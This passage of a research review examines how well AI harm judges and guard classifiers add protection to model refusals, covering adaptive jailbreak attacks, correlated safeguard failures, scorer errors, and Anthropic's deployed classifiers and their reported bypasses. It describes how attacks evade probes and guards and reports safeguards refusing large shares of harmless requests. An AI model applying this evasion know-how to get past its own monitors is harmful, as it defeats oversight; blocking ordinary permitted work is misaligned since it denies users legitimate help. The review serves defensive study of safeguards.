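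GPT-4 also caught far more of Brown and colleagues' joint suffixes than three commercial moderation services did. But GPT-4 was a much more capable model, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of special training. The Gemma comparison does isolate it, but only for one pair of small models. It gives no reason to think that self-judgments are at a disadvantage because they come from a general model.

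### Guards that reason before they answer

Recent guards often write out an analysis before their verdict, which might help them recognize disguised harmful prompts. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) trained Llama Guard 3 to do this with 1,000 examples. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same examples with only the verdicts. The table shows results for disguised prompts from a fixed test set. The figures for harmless prompts follow from the paper's reported precision and recall.

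| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Disguised harmful prompts flagged | Disguised harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3% | about 7% |
| Trained on verdicts only | 84.5% | about 17% |
| Trained to reason first | 92.1% | about 28% |

Most of the improvement came from training on the verdicts. Training the guard to reason as well raised its detection rate by 7.6 points but its false positive rate by about 11 points, so the guard trained without reasoning was slightly better at separating harmful from harmless disguised prompts. Asking the original guard to reason without further training lowered its detection rate slightly, to 48.7%.

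Lin and colleagues argue that reasoning did more than make the guard stricter, because the guard became less likely to flag undisguised prompts. They may be right, but the guard also seems to have begun treating disguise itself as a sign of harm. Many of its false positives were harmless prompts that used role-play or mentioned sensitive subjects. The results come from a single training run.

Other work also finds that reasoning has small or uncertain benefits for guards. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a classifier with 395 million parameters and no reasoning matched much larger reasoning guards at about a hundredth of the cost. The paper suggests that either reasoning is unnecessary or current tests are too easy to show its benefits. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) writes out its reasoning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails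 through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) describes a later guard that reasons internally and writes an explanation only on request. The later guard did slightly better on a fixed set of jailbreaks, by a score that also penalizes false positives. So if reasoning helps, the guard may not need to write it out.

These guards were specially trained to reason. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) comes closer to self-judgment because it used OpenAI's general gpt-oss models as guards and raised their reasoning effort. It measured how often a verdict changed when retrieved documents were added to the guard's context. High effort lowered this rate for the larger model by only about 0.5 percentage points for prompts and 1.5 for answers. The smaller model often used up its token limit while reasoning, and gave no verdict in about 20% of cases.

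A guard's average miss rate can also hide large differences between attacks. In their survey of guards, Wang and colleagues found that GuardReasoner, which reasons step by step, let through 28% of attack prompts on average. It caught every prompt with an optimized suffix but let through 96% of those from an attack that adapts over several conversation turns.

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested adaptive single-prompt attacks on Qwen3Guard and the reasoning guard YuFeng-XGuard. The attacker saw only the guards' responses and had at most 60 attempts per request. An attack succeeded if the disguised prompt kept its harmful intent and the guard passed it. An older attack fooled Qwen3Guard on 58.7% of requests and YuFeng-XGuard on 44.2%. Their new attack fooled them on 99.7% and 99.2%, after about three or four attempts on average. Reasoning may have helped against the older attack,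 though the guards also differ in other ways. It made almost no difference against the new one. YuFeng-XGuard blocked 6% of the harmless prompts in one test of excessive caution and 41% in another, so it was not especially permissive.

Qi and colleagues ran the same attack against the refusals of larger models. It succeeded on 93.7% of requests to GPT-5.5, after an average of 18 attempts, and on 78.2% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6, after an average of 28. Fooling the two guards was therefore easier than overcoming either model's refusals. This is partly because an attacker needs only a wrong verdict from a guard, but needs a harmful answer from a model that refuses. The guards are also smaller, with only about 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.5 or Claude might be much harder to fool if used as a guard, but the experiment did not test this.

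### Guards trained against evolving attackers

Qi and colleagues also used their attacker to train a guard. In each round, the attacker looks for new disguises that fool the current guard, and the guard then trains on the results. The attacker disguises harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so the guard can't succeed by treating every disguise as a sign of harm. Some of Brown and colleagues' judges seemed to treat suffixes that way.

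The method helped against types of attack that the researchers had left out of training. These attacks fooled an early version of the guard 54% of the time and the final version 26%. Training against an attacker with a fixed set of disguises lowered the rate much less, to 49%. When the attacker kept inventing disguises but received no feedback from the current guard, the rate was 38%.

The final guard blocked 2.4% of the harmless prompts in the first test of excessive caution and 20.0% in the second, less than half the rates for YuFeng-XGuard. The final guard's rate in the second test rose to 41% when the researchers left the harmless training prompts undisguised, and to 75% when they removed those prompts. Both changes also made the guard catch more harmful prompts, so the altered versions would look better if judged only on detection.

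A 26% success rate is still high if an attacker can try again, and the attacks that achieved it had not been adapted to the final guard. Attackers that had evolved for longer did well against earlier guards, succeeding 84% of the time in one case. Two other projects had trained models to refuse by pitting them against their own evolving attackers, and the *DARWIN* attack beat every model they released more than 92% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had a similar result with Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection detector trained specifically to withstand adaptive attacks. An attacker that learned from the detector's responses got past it in every case and redirected the protected model about as well as it would have without the detector.

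## Measurements of whether refusal and judgment fail together

How much protection a harmfulness judgment adds to refusal depends on how often both fail on the same prompt. Few researchers have tested the assumption, which developers often make, that different safeguards make different mistakes. The most detailed measurements cover safeguards other than self-judgment, and they rely on scorers that also make mistakes.

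### From two failure rates to a joint success rate

Suppose the refusal fails on a share *p₁* of harmful prompts and the judgment fails on a share *p₂* of the same prompts. Then

joint success rate = *p₁p₂* + ρ √( *p₁*(1 − *p₁*) *p₂*(1 − *p₂*) ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent, positive if they tend to coincide, and negative if each check tends to work where the other fails. The formula follows from the definition of correlation. For variables that are always 0 or 1, such as *cᵢ* and *jᵢ*, ρ is the average of *cᵢjᵢ* minus *p₁p₂*, divided by the two standard deviations, √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)) and √(*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)). The average of *cᵢjᵢ* is the joint success rate.

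If refusal fails on 40% of prompts and judgment on 20%, the results are:

| Correlation ρ | Joint success rate |
|---|---|
| −0.41 (lowest possible) | 0 |
| 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | about 0.18 |
| 0.61 (highest possible) | 0.20 |

Even with a correlation of 0.5 between refusal failures and judgment failures, adding the judgment cuts the attacker's success rate from 40% to 18%. Correlated failures make a second check less useful, but it still helps unless it misses every attack that refusal misses.

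The correlation (ρ) between refusal failures and judgment failures can reach 1 only if both checks fail equally often, so it can be low even when the failures overlap almost as much as possible. In Ding and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-70B misjudged few disguised prompts but answered nearly all of those, and ρ was only about 0.2. In Brown and colleagues' joint attacks on Vicuna, ρ was about 0.06 when the judge read only prompts and about 0.5 when it also read the answers.

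### Three questions that are easy to confuse

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) separate three questions about a pair of safeguards. They use "behavior" to mean a harmful task an attacker wants the model to perform.

- Can an attacker get the same behaviors past each safeguard, using a different prompt for each?
- Do both safeguards fail on the same prompt?
- How often does an attacker succeed against the assembled system?

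The formula applies only when both safeguards face the same prompts. Suppose that, for one behavior, prompt A gets past the model's refusal and prompt B gets past the judge. If the judge flags A and the model refuses B, neither prompt gets past both safeguards, though an attacker who targets both at once might still find a prompt that does. Showing that each safeguard can be bypassed for the same behavior therefore doesn't show that the same prompt bypasses both. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that an earlier version of their paper measured whether the same behaviors were reachable but described the safeguards as failing on the same inputs.

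### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B and attacked them with 100 harmful behaviors, then later repeated the experiment with Llama-2-7B. A likelihood filter and a token-anomaly test check for strange text. A guard model with 8 billion parameters checks prompts and answers. Two simple classifiers, called probes, use the model's activations at an early and a middle layer. The last two safeguards change how the model answers. A system prompt encourages refusal, and an aggregator takes a majority vote over answers to slightly altered copies of the prompt.

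The attacker knew about each safeguard and tried to get a harmful answer past it. The researchers ran this attack three times, then tested a second attack with the same objective but about a thirtieth as many attempts. They also ran every safeguard on the same 800 prompts, taken from all the searches in one run of the first attack.

| Safeguard on Vicuna-7B | ASR, first attack | ASR, second attack | Blocked of 800 shared prompts |
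|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 0 |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% | 0 |
| Token-anomaly test | 74% | 24% | 7 |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% | 0 |
| Middle-layer probe | 73% | 21% | 30 |
| Prompt encouraging refusal | 75% | 7% | does not block |
| Aggregator | 65% | 19% | does not block |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 786 |

The guard cut the success rate of the first attack from 74% to 3%, but the second attack succeeded 19% of the time despite making far fewer attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the guard still stopped 81% of the second attack's attempts. However, 78% of that attack's attempts failed with no safeguard, so the guard may have contributed very little. This comparison is rough because the two rates come from separate searches. The prompt encouraging refusal had no effect on the first attack but a large effect on the second. A developer who had tested only one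 attack would have chosen the wrong safeguard for the other.

### Correlation caused by difficult requests

Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this alone makes two checks fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, half of a set of requests might be easy and half hard, with each check failing on 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, independently within each half. Each check then fails on 50% of requests overall, so independent failures would coincide on 25%. These failures coincide on 41%, a correlation of 0.64, although the only weakness the checks share is that both fail more often on the easy requests.

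To allow for this, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the first attack repeatedly on Vicuna with no safeguard and compared which behaviors succeeded each time. The three comparisons gave correlations of 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, averaging 0.620. Two safeguards' failures would have to correlate more strongly than this before anyone could attribute them to a shared weakness.

No pair's correlation was clearly above 0.620. Among the 15 pairs without the guard, correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five were above 0.620, but the largest exceeded it by only 0.026, much less than the spread among the three control values. Adjusting for how easily each behavior succeeded without a safeguard removed 71% of the average correlation between pairs. The safeguards still often fail together, but the experiment can't show that similarities between them are the reason. Whatever the reason, a second safeguard gives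 a developer less protection than it would if the two failed independently.

The six pairs that included the guard had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110. These values are low mostly because very few attacks got past the guard, which left few failures for it to share with the others. They are therefore weak evidence that the guard catches what the others miss because it works differently.

The method is least informative about strong safeguards, which is a serious gap. Without a safeguard, the attack on Llama-2 succeeded on only about 15% of behaviors, and the control correlation ranged from 0.171 to 0.504. No useful comparison between pairs was possible.

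Long before language models, Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of the same program did not fail independently, as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recounts. The 2026 paper studies rule-based and language-model checks on AI agents' actions. Its adjustment for difficulty could not isolate the cause of shared failures either.

### Two safeguards on the same prompt

On the 800 shared prompts, the likelihood filter and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked anything. Every prompt that worked on Vicuna without defenses also got past both. Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend running the same prompts on the undefended model, because otherwise two safeguards that do nothing appear to share a blind spot.

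A safeguard can also block many prompts without adding much protection. On Llama-2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 shared prompts, but its failures still correlated at 0.965 with those of the undefended model. Most of the prompts it blocked would not have produced a harmful answer anyway. Similarly, a model that flags most attack prompts when judging them itself may mainly be flagging those it would refuse.

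Of the seven safeguards, the middle-layer probe comes closest to a model's own recognition of harm, because it uses the internal signals of the model that answers. On undisguised prompts, its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was 0.93. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

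The probe blocked 89 of the 100 undisguised harmful prompts but none of the 300 attacked ones, because the attack lowered scores so far that all 300 fell below the threshold. The high AUROC was measured on undisguised prompts, so it did not reflect this failure.

That attack was designed to evade the probe, but the probe seems to have been easy to evade. The researchers also tested 100 prompts from a search against Vicuna with no safeguard, and adding the probe reduced their success rate only from 76% to 75%. These prompts were designed to get an answer, but a side effect was apparently that the probe failed to detect the harm, as with some attacks in *HARC*.

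The early-layer probe was a poor harm detector from the start. Its AUROC was 0.64 for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones but 0.87 for separating two collections of harmless prompts, so it was detecting topic or style more than harm.

### The assembled system

The simplest way to estimate the security of a whole system is to test each safeguard separately and count the behaviors that get past all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed compared such estimates with the results of attacks on the assembled safeguards.

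| Safeguards on Vicuna-7B | Estimate from separate tests | ASR against the assembled system | ASR against the strongest safeguard alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly test and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The estimates were too optimistic except with all seven safeguards, when almost nothing got through. Neither pair in the table did better than its stronger member alone, and neither did two other pairs. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between estimate and result to interactions between the safeguards.

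Chance differences between attack runs could explain much of the 7 to 9 point gaps for the four pairs. Two runs of the attack on Vicuna without any safeguard each succeeded on about 74% of behaviors, with a correlation of 0.62, which implies that about 67% of behaviors succeeded in both runs. Treating these runs as tests of two different safeguards would therefore underestimate the attack's success rate by 7 points, even though there were no safeguards. Whatever the cause of the gaps, separate attacks on refusal and judgment can't replace an attack on both.

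Interactions between the safeguards clearly increased false positives. Vicuna alone refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, and adding the guard raised this to 26%. Counting every prompt that at least one safeguard refused by itself gave an estimate of 60% for the full system, but it refused 83% in all three runs, including 23 prompts that no safeguard refused by itself. The seven safeguards together stopped nearly every attack, but they also refused 398 of a second set of 400 harmless prompts, which would have made the system unusable for almost everyone.

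### Whether models with the same training share weaknesses

When a model judges itself, the judge has exactly the same training as the model that answers. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, investigated how far shared training leads to shared weaknesses, though only for refusals. For each of 25 collections of pretraining data, they took three 1-billion-parameter models that other researchers had pretrained separately on that collection. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models.

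Each of the 150 models gave 20 responses to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. Chang and colleagues measured how often each model failed to refuse each prompt, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. They corrected the correlations for the randomness of having only 20 responses per prompt.

| What the two models share | Correlation across prompts | Best attack type on one model is also best on the other | Success of one model's most effective prompts on the other, relative to the first |
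|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.984 | 67% | 99% |
| The same data, separate pretraining | 0.811 | 27% | 93% |
| Neither | 0.779 | not reported | 92% |

Most of the drop in correlation came from repeating the pretraining, and changing the data added little. Even when the researchers repeated the pretraining with the same random seed, the correlation was only 0.844. Which jailbreaks work best on a model therefore depends partly on random variation in its training run.

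However, a prompt that works on one model usually works on others too. The top 10% of prompts on one model were still 92% as effective on a model with different pretraining data. Some jailbreaks are strong, and some requests are hard to refuse. When Chang and colleagues removed these two effects from a subset of the prompts, the difference between the first two rows of correlations grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The details of what works vary a lot between training runs, but this may matter little to an attacker who wants any working jailbreak.

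If harmfulness judgments inherit weaknesses from pretraining in the same way, a model's own judgment would share more weaknesses with its refusals than a guard built on a different model would. This is only a guess, because the study never asked the models to judge harmfulness. It also used a fixed set of prompts, and an attacker who adapts could make up for the differences between models.

### How scoring errors change the results

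Chang and colleagues used WildGuard as the scorer and checked it against their own labels on 1,200 responses from four models. The models failed to refuse an average of 47.7% of the time according to WildGuard, but 30.1% according to the human labels. WildGuard labeled 212 refusals as compliance, but only 10 compliant answers as refusals.

Two numbers describe such errors. Precision is the share of the scorer's positive verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of true positives that the scorer finds. Together they link the measured rate to the true one:

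true rate = measured rate × precision / recall.

WildGuard had a precision of 0.613 and a recall of 0.971, so its measured rate of 0.477 corresponds to a true rate of about 0.301 (0.477 × 0.613 / 0.971). With human labels, the study's main comparison still showed that models built on the same pretrained model resembled each other more than models pretrained separately, although the difference in raw correlation fell from 0.203 to 0.156.

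Scorers can also undercount successful attacks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments, the scorer sometimes refused to grade a response, usually after an attack had succeeded. Counting those refusals as failed attacks would have lowered success rates by 7 to 9 points, so the researchers used a second scorer for them. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reduces the problem by using a grading model without the usual safety restrictions. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, one author also labeled 618 responses, most of them hard cases. Using these labels raised the measured attack success rate by up to 6 points and lowered the control correlation from 0.620 to 0.594. Among pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard, none had a correlation above the new control value.

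Different scorers can produce very different attack success rates. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four scorers on 596 responses that people had already labeled. The attack success rates below follow from Gao's reported precision and recall.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR on the same responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
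| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The HarmBench classifier was trained for this task, while the other three are small general models given a short instruction. Gao did not tune that instruction, so better wording might have raised their recall. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports a related failure in general models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which tend to label compliance as evasion when sorting responses into four classes. It contrasts them with specially trained judges of similar size that match GPT-4.

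Gao suggests multiplying reported success rates by the scorer's precision. This correction works for the HarmBench classifier because its recall is close to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B, the correction would lower a reported rate that is already far too low.

Scorers can also miss harm because of how a response looks. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite responses in other styles without changing whether they were harmful. The HarmBench classifier missed 12% of the harmful responses in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. WildGuard, the most accurate of four scorers on the original responses, missed every harmful response when the researchers added harmless text around it.

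In Gao's tests, similar additions reversed 57 to 100% of the general models' correct "harmful" verdicts, but only 3.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. Gao concludes that researchers should prefer specially trained classifiers, but the WildGuard result shows that special training is not enough. An attacker with the HarmBench classifier's weights also reversed 21 of 30 confident verdicts. A low attack success rate may therefore mean that a model resisted the attacks, or that its harmful answers fooled the scorer.

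### Why optimizing against a judge selects for its errors

Some attacks keep attempts when a scorer labels the response harmful, which can include harmless responses that the scorer has mislabeled. If harmful responses are hard to obtain and scorer errors are easy to find, the attack will collect mostly mislabeled responses.

Repeated attempts are enough to cause this. Suppose a scorer wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless responses, and an attack makes *N* attempts per request. If errors on different attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

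1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*.

With *f* = 1% and 100 attempts, this is 63%, so an attack that never obtained a harmful answer would seem to succeed on almost two thirds of requests. An attack that optimizes its prompts against the scorer can produce even more false successes, because the optimization favors whatever raises the score, including features unrelated to harm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that this happens. The researchers ran five attacks on four open-weight models. Human labelers reviewed 6,642 responses that an automated scorer had flagged as harmful and judged only 1,437 (22%) to be harmful. One attack, which made up to 10,000 attempts per request, had the highest measured success rate in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the scorer's precision.

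The researchers then tested four other scorers on an evenly balanced selection of these responses and found that their accuracy was often close to chance. This suggests that scorers are unreliable on the responses that decide whether an attack has worked. They may do better in general, because the sample left out everything that the first scorer had passed, including most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to score.

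Using several scorers helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found some behaviors on which almost all the scorers agreed and were usually wrong. Chang and colleagues used a less selective sample, on which WildGuard and a second scorer were right 91 to 95% of the time when they agreed.

An attacker can use the same kind of search against a judge used as a safeguard. If the judge misses 1% of the versions of a harmful prompt, and its mistakes are independent, an attacker with 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. A safeguard's mistake lets the prompt through, while a scorer's mistake only makes the attack look more successful than it was.

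Both kinds of error can affect a measured joint success rate. Suppose a scorer calls 50 out of 100 answers harmful, and 40 of them really are. A judge that reads the answers blocks 36 of the 40 harmful ones and 1 of the 10 harmless ones. Thirteen answers get past the judge and count as joint successes, but only 4 are harmful. The scorer's precision was 80% before the judge removed most of the harmful answers, and 31% afterward. Multiplying the measured 13% rate by the original 80% precision would give about 10%, but the true rate is 4%. Brown and colleagues faced this risk when their judges read answers, because they scored compliance only by checking for refusal words.

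The count can also be too low. If the scorer and the judge are similar models, a disguised answer that fools the judge may also fool the scorer, so a real joint success goes uncounted. To correct for either error, people have to label a sample of the answers that got past the judge, including some that the scorer rated harmless.

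## Tests of deployed systems

Companies test safeguards on the models they sell, and some pay outsiders to try to break those safeguards. These tests use much more capable models than most laboratory experiments do, and successful attackers can earn thousands of dollars. A company can also count false alarms in real conversations rather than on test prompts. Most of the detailed results come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in them. Nearly all the judges are guard models, so the results are only indirect evidence about self-judgment. But they are the best evidence of how long skilled people need to defeat both a strong model's refusals and a good judge.

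Most of these tests look for universal jailbreaks, which are single approaches that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a domain, such as chemical weapons. A system can therefore pass such a test even if attackers got past its judge on several questions. Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need reliable help with many steps to build a weapon.

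### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic described its guard models for Claude in *Constitutional Classifiers* in January 2025. The classifiers are trained on examples that a language model generates from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checks the prompt, and a second checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway.

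For the first test, Anthropic built both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. This was close to self-judgment, except that the classifiers had extra training. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for prizes of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards gives. The most successful reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the automated grading. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical.

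The researchers then used a random tenth of the participants' prompts to measure what each safeguard contributed.

| Safeguards on Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Refusal training | about 14% |
| Refusal training and prompt classifier | 2% |
| Refusal training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The last two rows are joint success rates, because an attack had to get past both the refusals and the classifiers. Refusal training lowered the success rate by only about an eighth, while the two classifiers removed about 96% of what was left. Participants were trying to defeat both kinds of safeguard, so in this test the classifiers were far more robust than the refusals. Even the model with no safeguards gave detailed enough answers to only 16% of the prompts. The researchers think this is because participants changed the meaning of the questions to get past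 the safeguards, which is another example of how a joint attack can leave the attacker with less useful answers.

Anthropic next trained smaller and less cautious classifiers to guard a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. On a fixed set of machine-generated jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model's refusals alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. They added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

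The researchers also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet itself as the judge, with instructions but no extra training, which is the closest the paper comes to testing self-judgment. The trained classifiers stopped more jailbreaks, refused fewer harmless requests and cost less, even when the prompted judge could reason first or was given 32 examples. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite with Gemma 2, where the prompted general model beat the specially trained guard. Anthropic's classifiers had an advantage because they covered only one narrow subject and the researchers used jailbreak data to set the classifiers' thresholds. Still, the result suggests that a developer who relies on untrained self-judgment may lose a good deal of robustness.

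### The public challenge

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a week. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to an update to the announcement of *Constitutional Classifiers*, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Four of them got through all eight questions, all in the last two days. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline.

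The participants had two advantages over real attackers. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as attacks came in. But a government or a criminal group could spend much more than a week on the problem. The challenge shows that refusals and a strong judge can fail together, though it took hundreds of people several days to achieve this.

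### Judging the prompt and answer together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in these classifiers. Some attacks hid the harmful request from the classifier that read prompts. Others produced answers that looked harmless to a judge that had not seen the prompt, as Brown and colleagues' attack on Vicuna had done.

Such attacks can also make a model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions without an attack, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The large difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce accuracy less.

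Anthropic's solution was a classifier that reads each answer together with its prompt. Later versions reduced compute by sending only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. The table compares four systems. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gives.

| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost of the safeguard, relative to the first |
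|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Compute use fell sharply, and refusal rates are far below the prototype's 44%. The gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, testers would expect to find about four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, but they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions, the prizes and the Claude model under attack also changed between some of the tests.

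The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 and relies partly on that model's own recognition of harm. A probe scores every exchange using Sonnet's activations. When that score is high enough, which happened in about 5.5% of real traffic, a separate guard model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

In tests on about 7,000 older jailbreak exchanges, a probe of this kind did nearly as well as a guard built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the two together did better than either alone. The probe's and guard's scores were also less correlated than those of two separate guard models. This is some evidence that a model's internal signals can catch attacks that an outside judge misses, even though the signals come from the model under attack. But the researchers chose the best weighting for the combination using the same data they tested it on, and the older attacks were not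 designed to fool the probe.

Unlike an either/or gate, the two-stage design also doesn't force an attacker to fool both the probe and the guard model. If the attacker keeps the probe's score low enough, the exchange never reaches the guard model. Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacks easily fooled a simpler probe on Vicuna in this way. Anthropic reduces the risk by setting a low threshold, so that the probe sends the guard model about a hundred times as many exchanges as the system finally blocks. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the complete system and found one high-risk jailbreak, after 30 hours of work, and no universal one.

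Whether a test finds a universal jailbreak depends heavily on who does the testing. Nobody in Anthropic's prize program found one for the two-stage version either. But *Constitutional Classifiers++* acknowledges in a footnote that experts outside the program found some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The program's results alone therefore could not show that no universal jailbreak existed.

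### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with new classifiers for requests that involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or that try to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is not comparable to the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many exchanges and the new classifiers cover much more.

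Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, made progress toward one in a brief initial test. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 complied with none of an outside partner's harmful cybersecurity requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. These attacks were static, so the institute's progress is more informative.

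The number of hours is also less reassuring than it sounds. In the 2025 challenge, participants found one clearly universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If such jailbreaks turned up at the same average rate for Fable 5, 1,000 hours of testing would still find none about three quarters of the time. Real use can't settle whether they exist, because an attack that fools the judge looks like an ordinary conversation in the records, and someone who finds one may keep it secret. Anthropic does retain all traffic to the model for 30 days, partly to look for attacks that the classifiers missed.

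Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government imposed export controls on it, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past the safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) said that the restriction on cyberattacks had lasted only days.

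Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The classifiers are designed to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers bypassed the classifiers only within this margin.

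Both views can be right. The classifiers failed, because they let through something that Anthropic had set them to block, but the failure seems to have given attackers little that they could not get elsewhere. Under a draft severity scale that Anthropic published after restoring access, a jailbreak gets the lowest rating if the result adds nothing to what existing tools can do, however easily the attack fooled the classifier. The scale may help a company decide which problems to fix first, but measuring a judge's robustness would require counting the low-rated jailbreaks as well.

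Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. The blocking rate covers only that technique, not adaptive attacks on the new classifier.

False alarms caused the most disruption in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier in August reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but the announcement doesn't give attack success rates from before and after the change. Readers therefore can't tell whether the classifier just got better at separating harmful questions from harmless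 ones or also became easier to fool.

### Separating refusals from blocks

An attacker who fails against a deployed system often can't tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the attack. McKenzie and colleagues pointed out that concealing the difference makes attacks harder, but it also makes public results harder to interpret. In June 2026, a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the method only got the model to continue despite its own refusals, and that this does not disable the separate classifiers. If so, the researcher had shown that the model's refusals could fail, but not that the refusals and classifiers could fail together. *Same Model, Different Hat* (McCauley and Schulz, 2025), from the security vendor HiddenLayer, demonstrated that both safeguards could fail together in OpenAI's Guardrails, a set of safety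 tools in which the judge can be the same type of model as the one it protects. The paper did not measure how often this happens.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), the largest independent test of recent Claude models, shows how much this distinction matters. It tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1 with automated black-box attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful. In the table, the adaptive search revises its prompts based on the model's replies, while the persuasive rewording gets no feedback.

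| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Rewording and search: prompts that got any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Persuasive rewording, replies only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |
| Adaptive search, replies only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |

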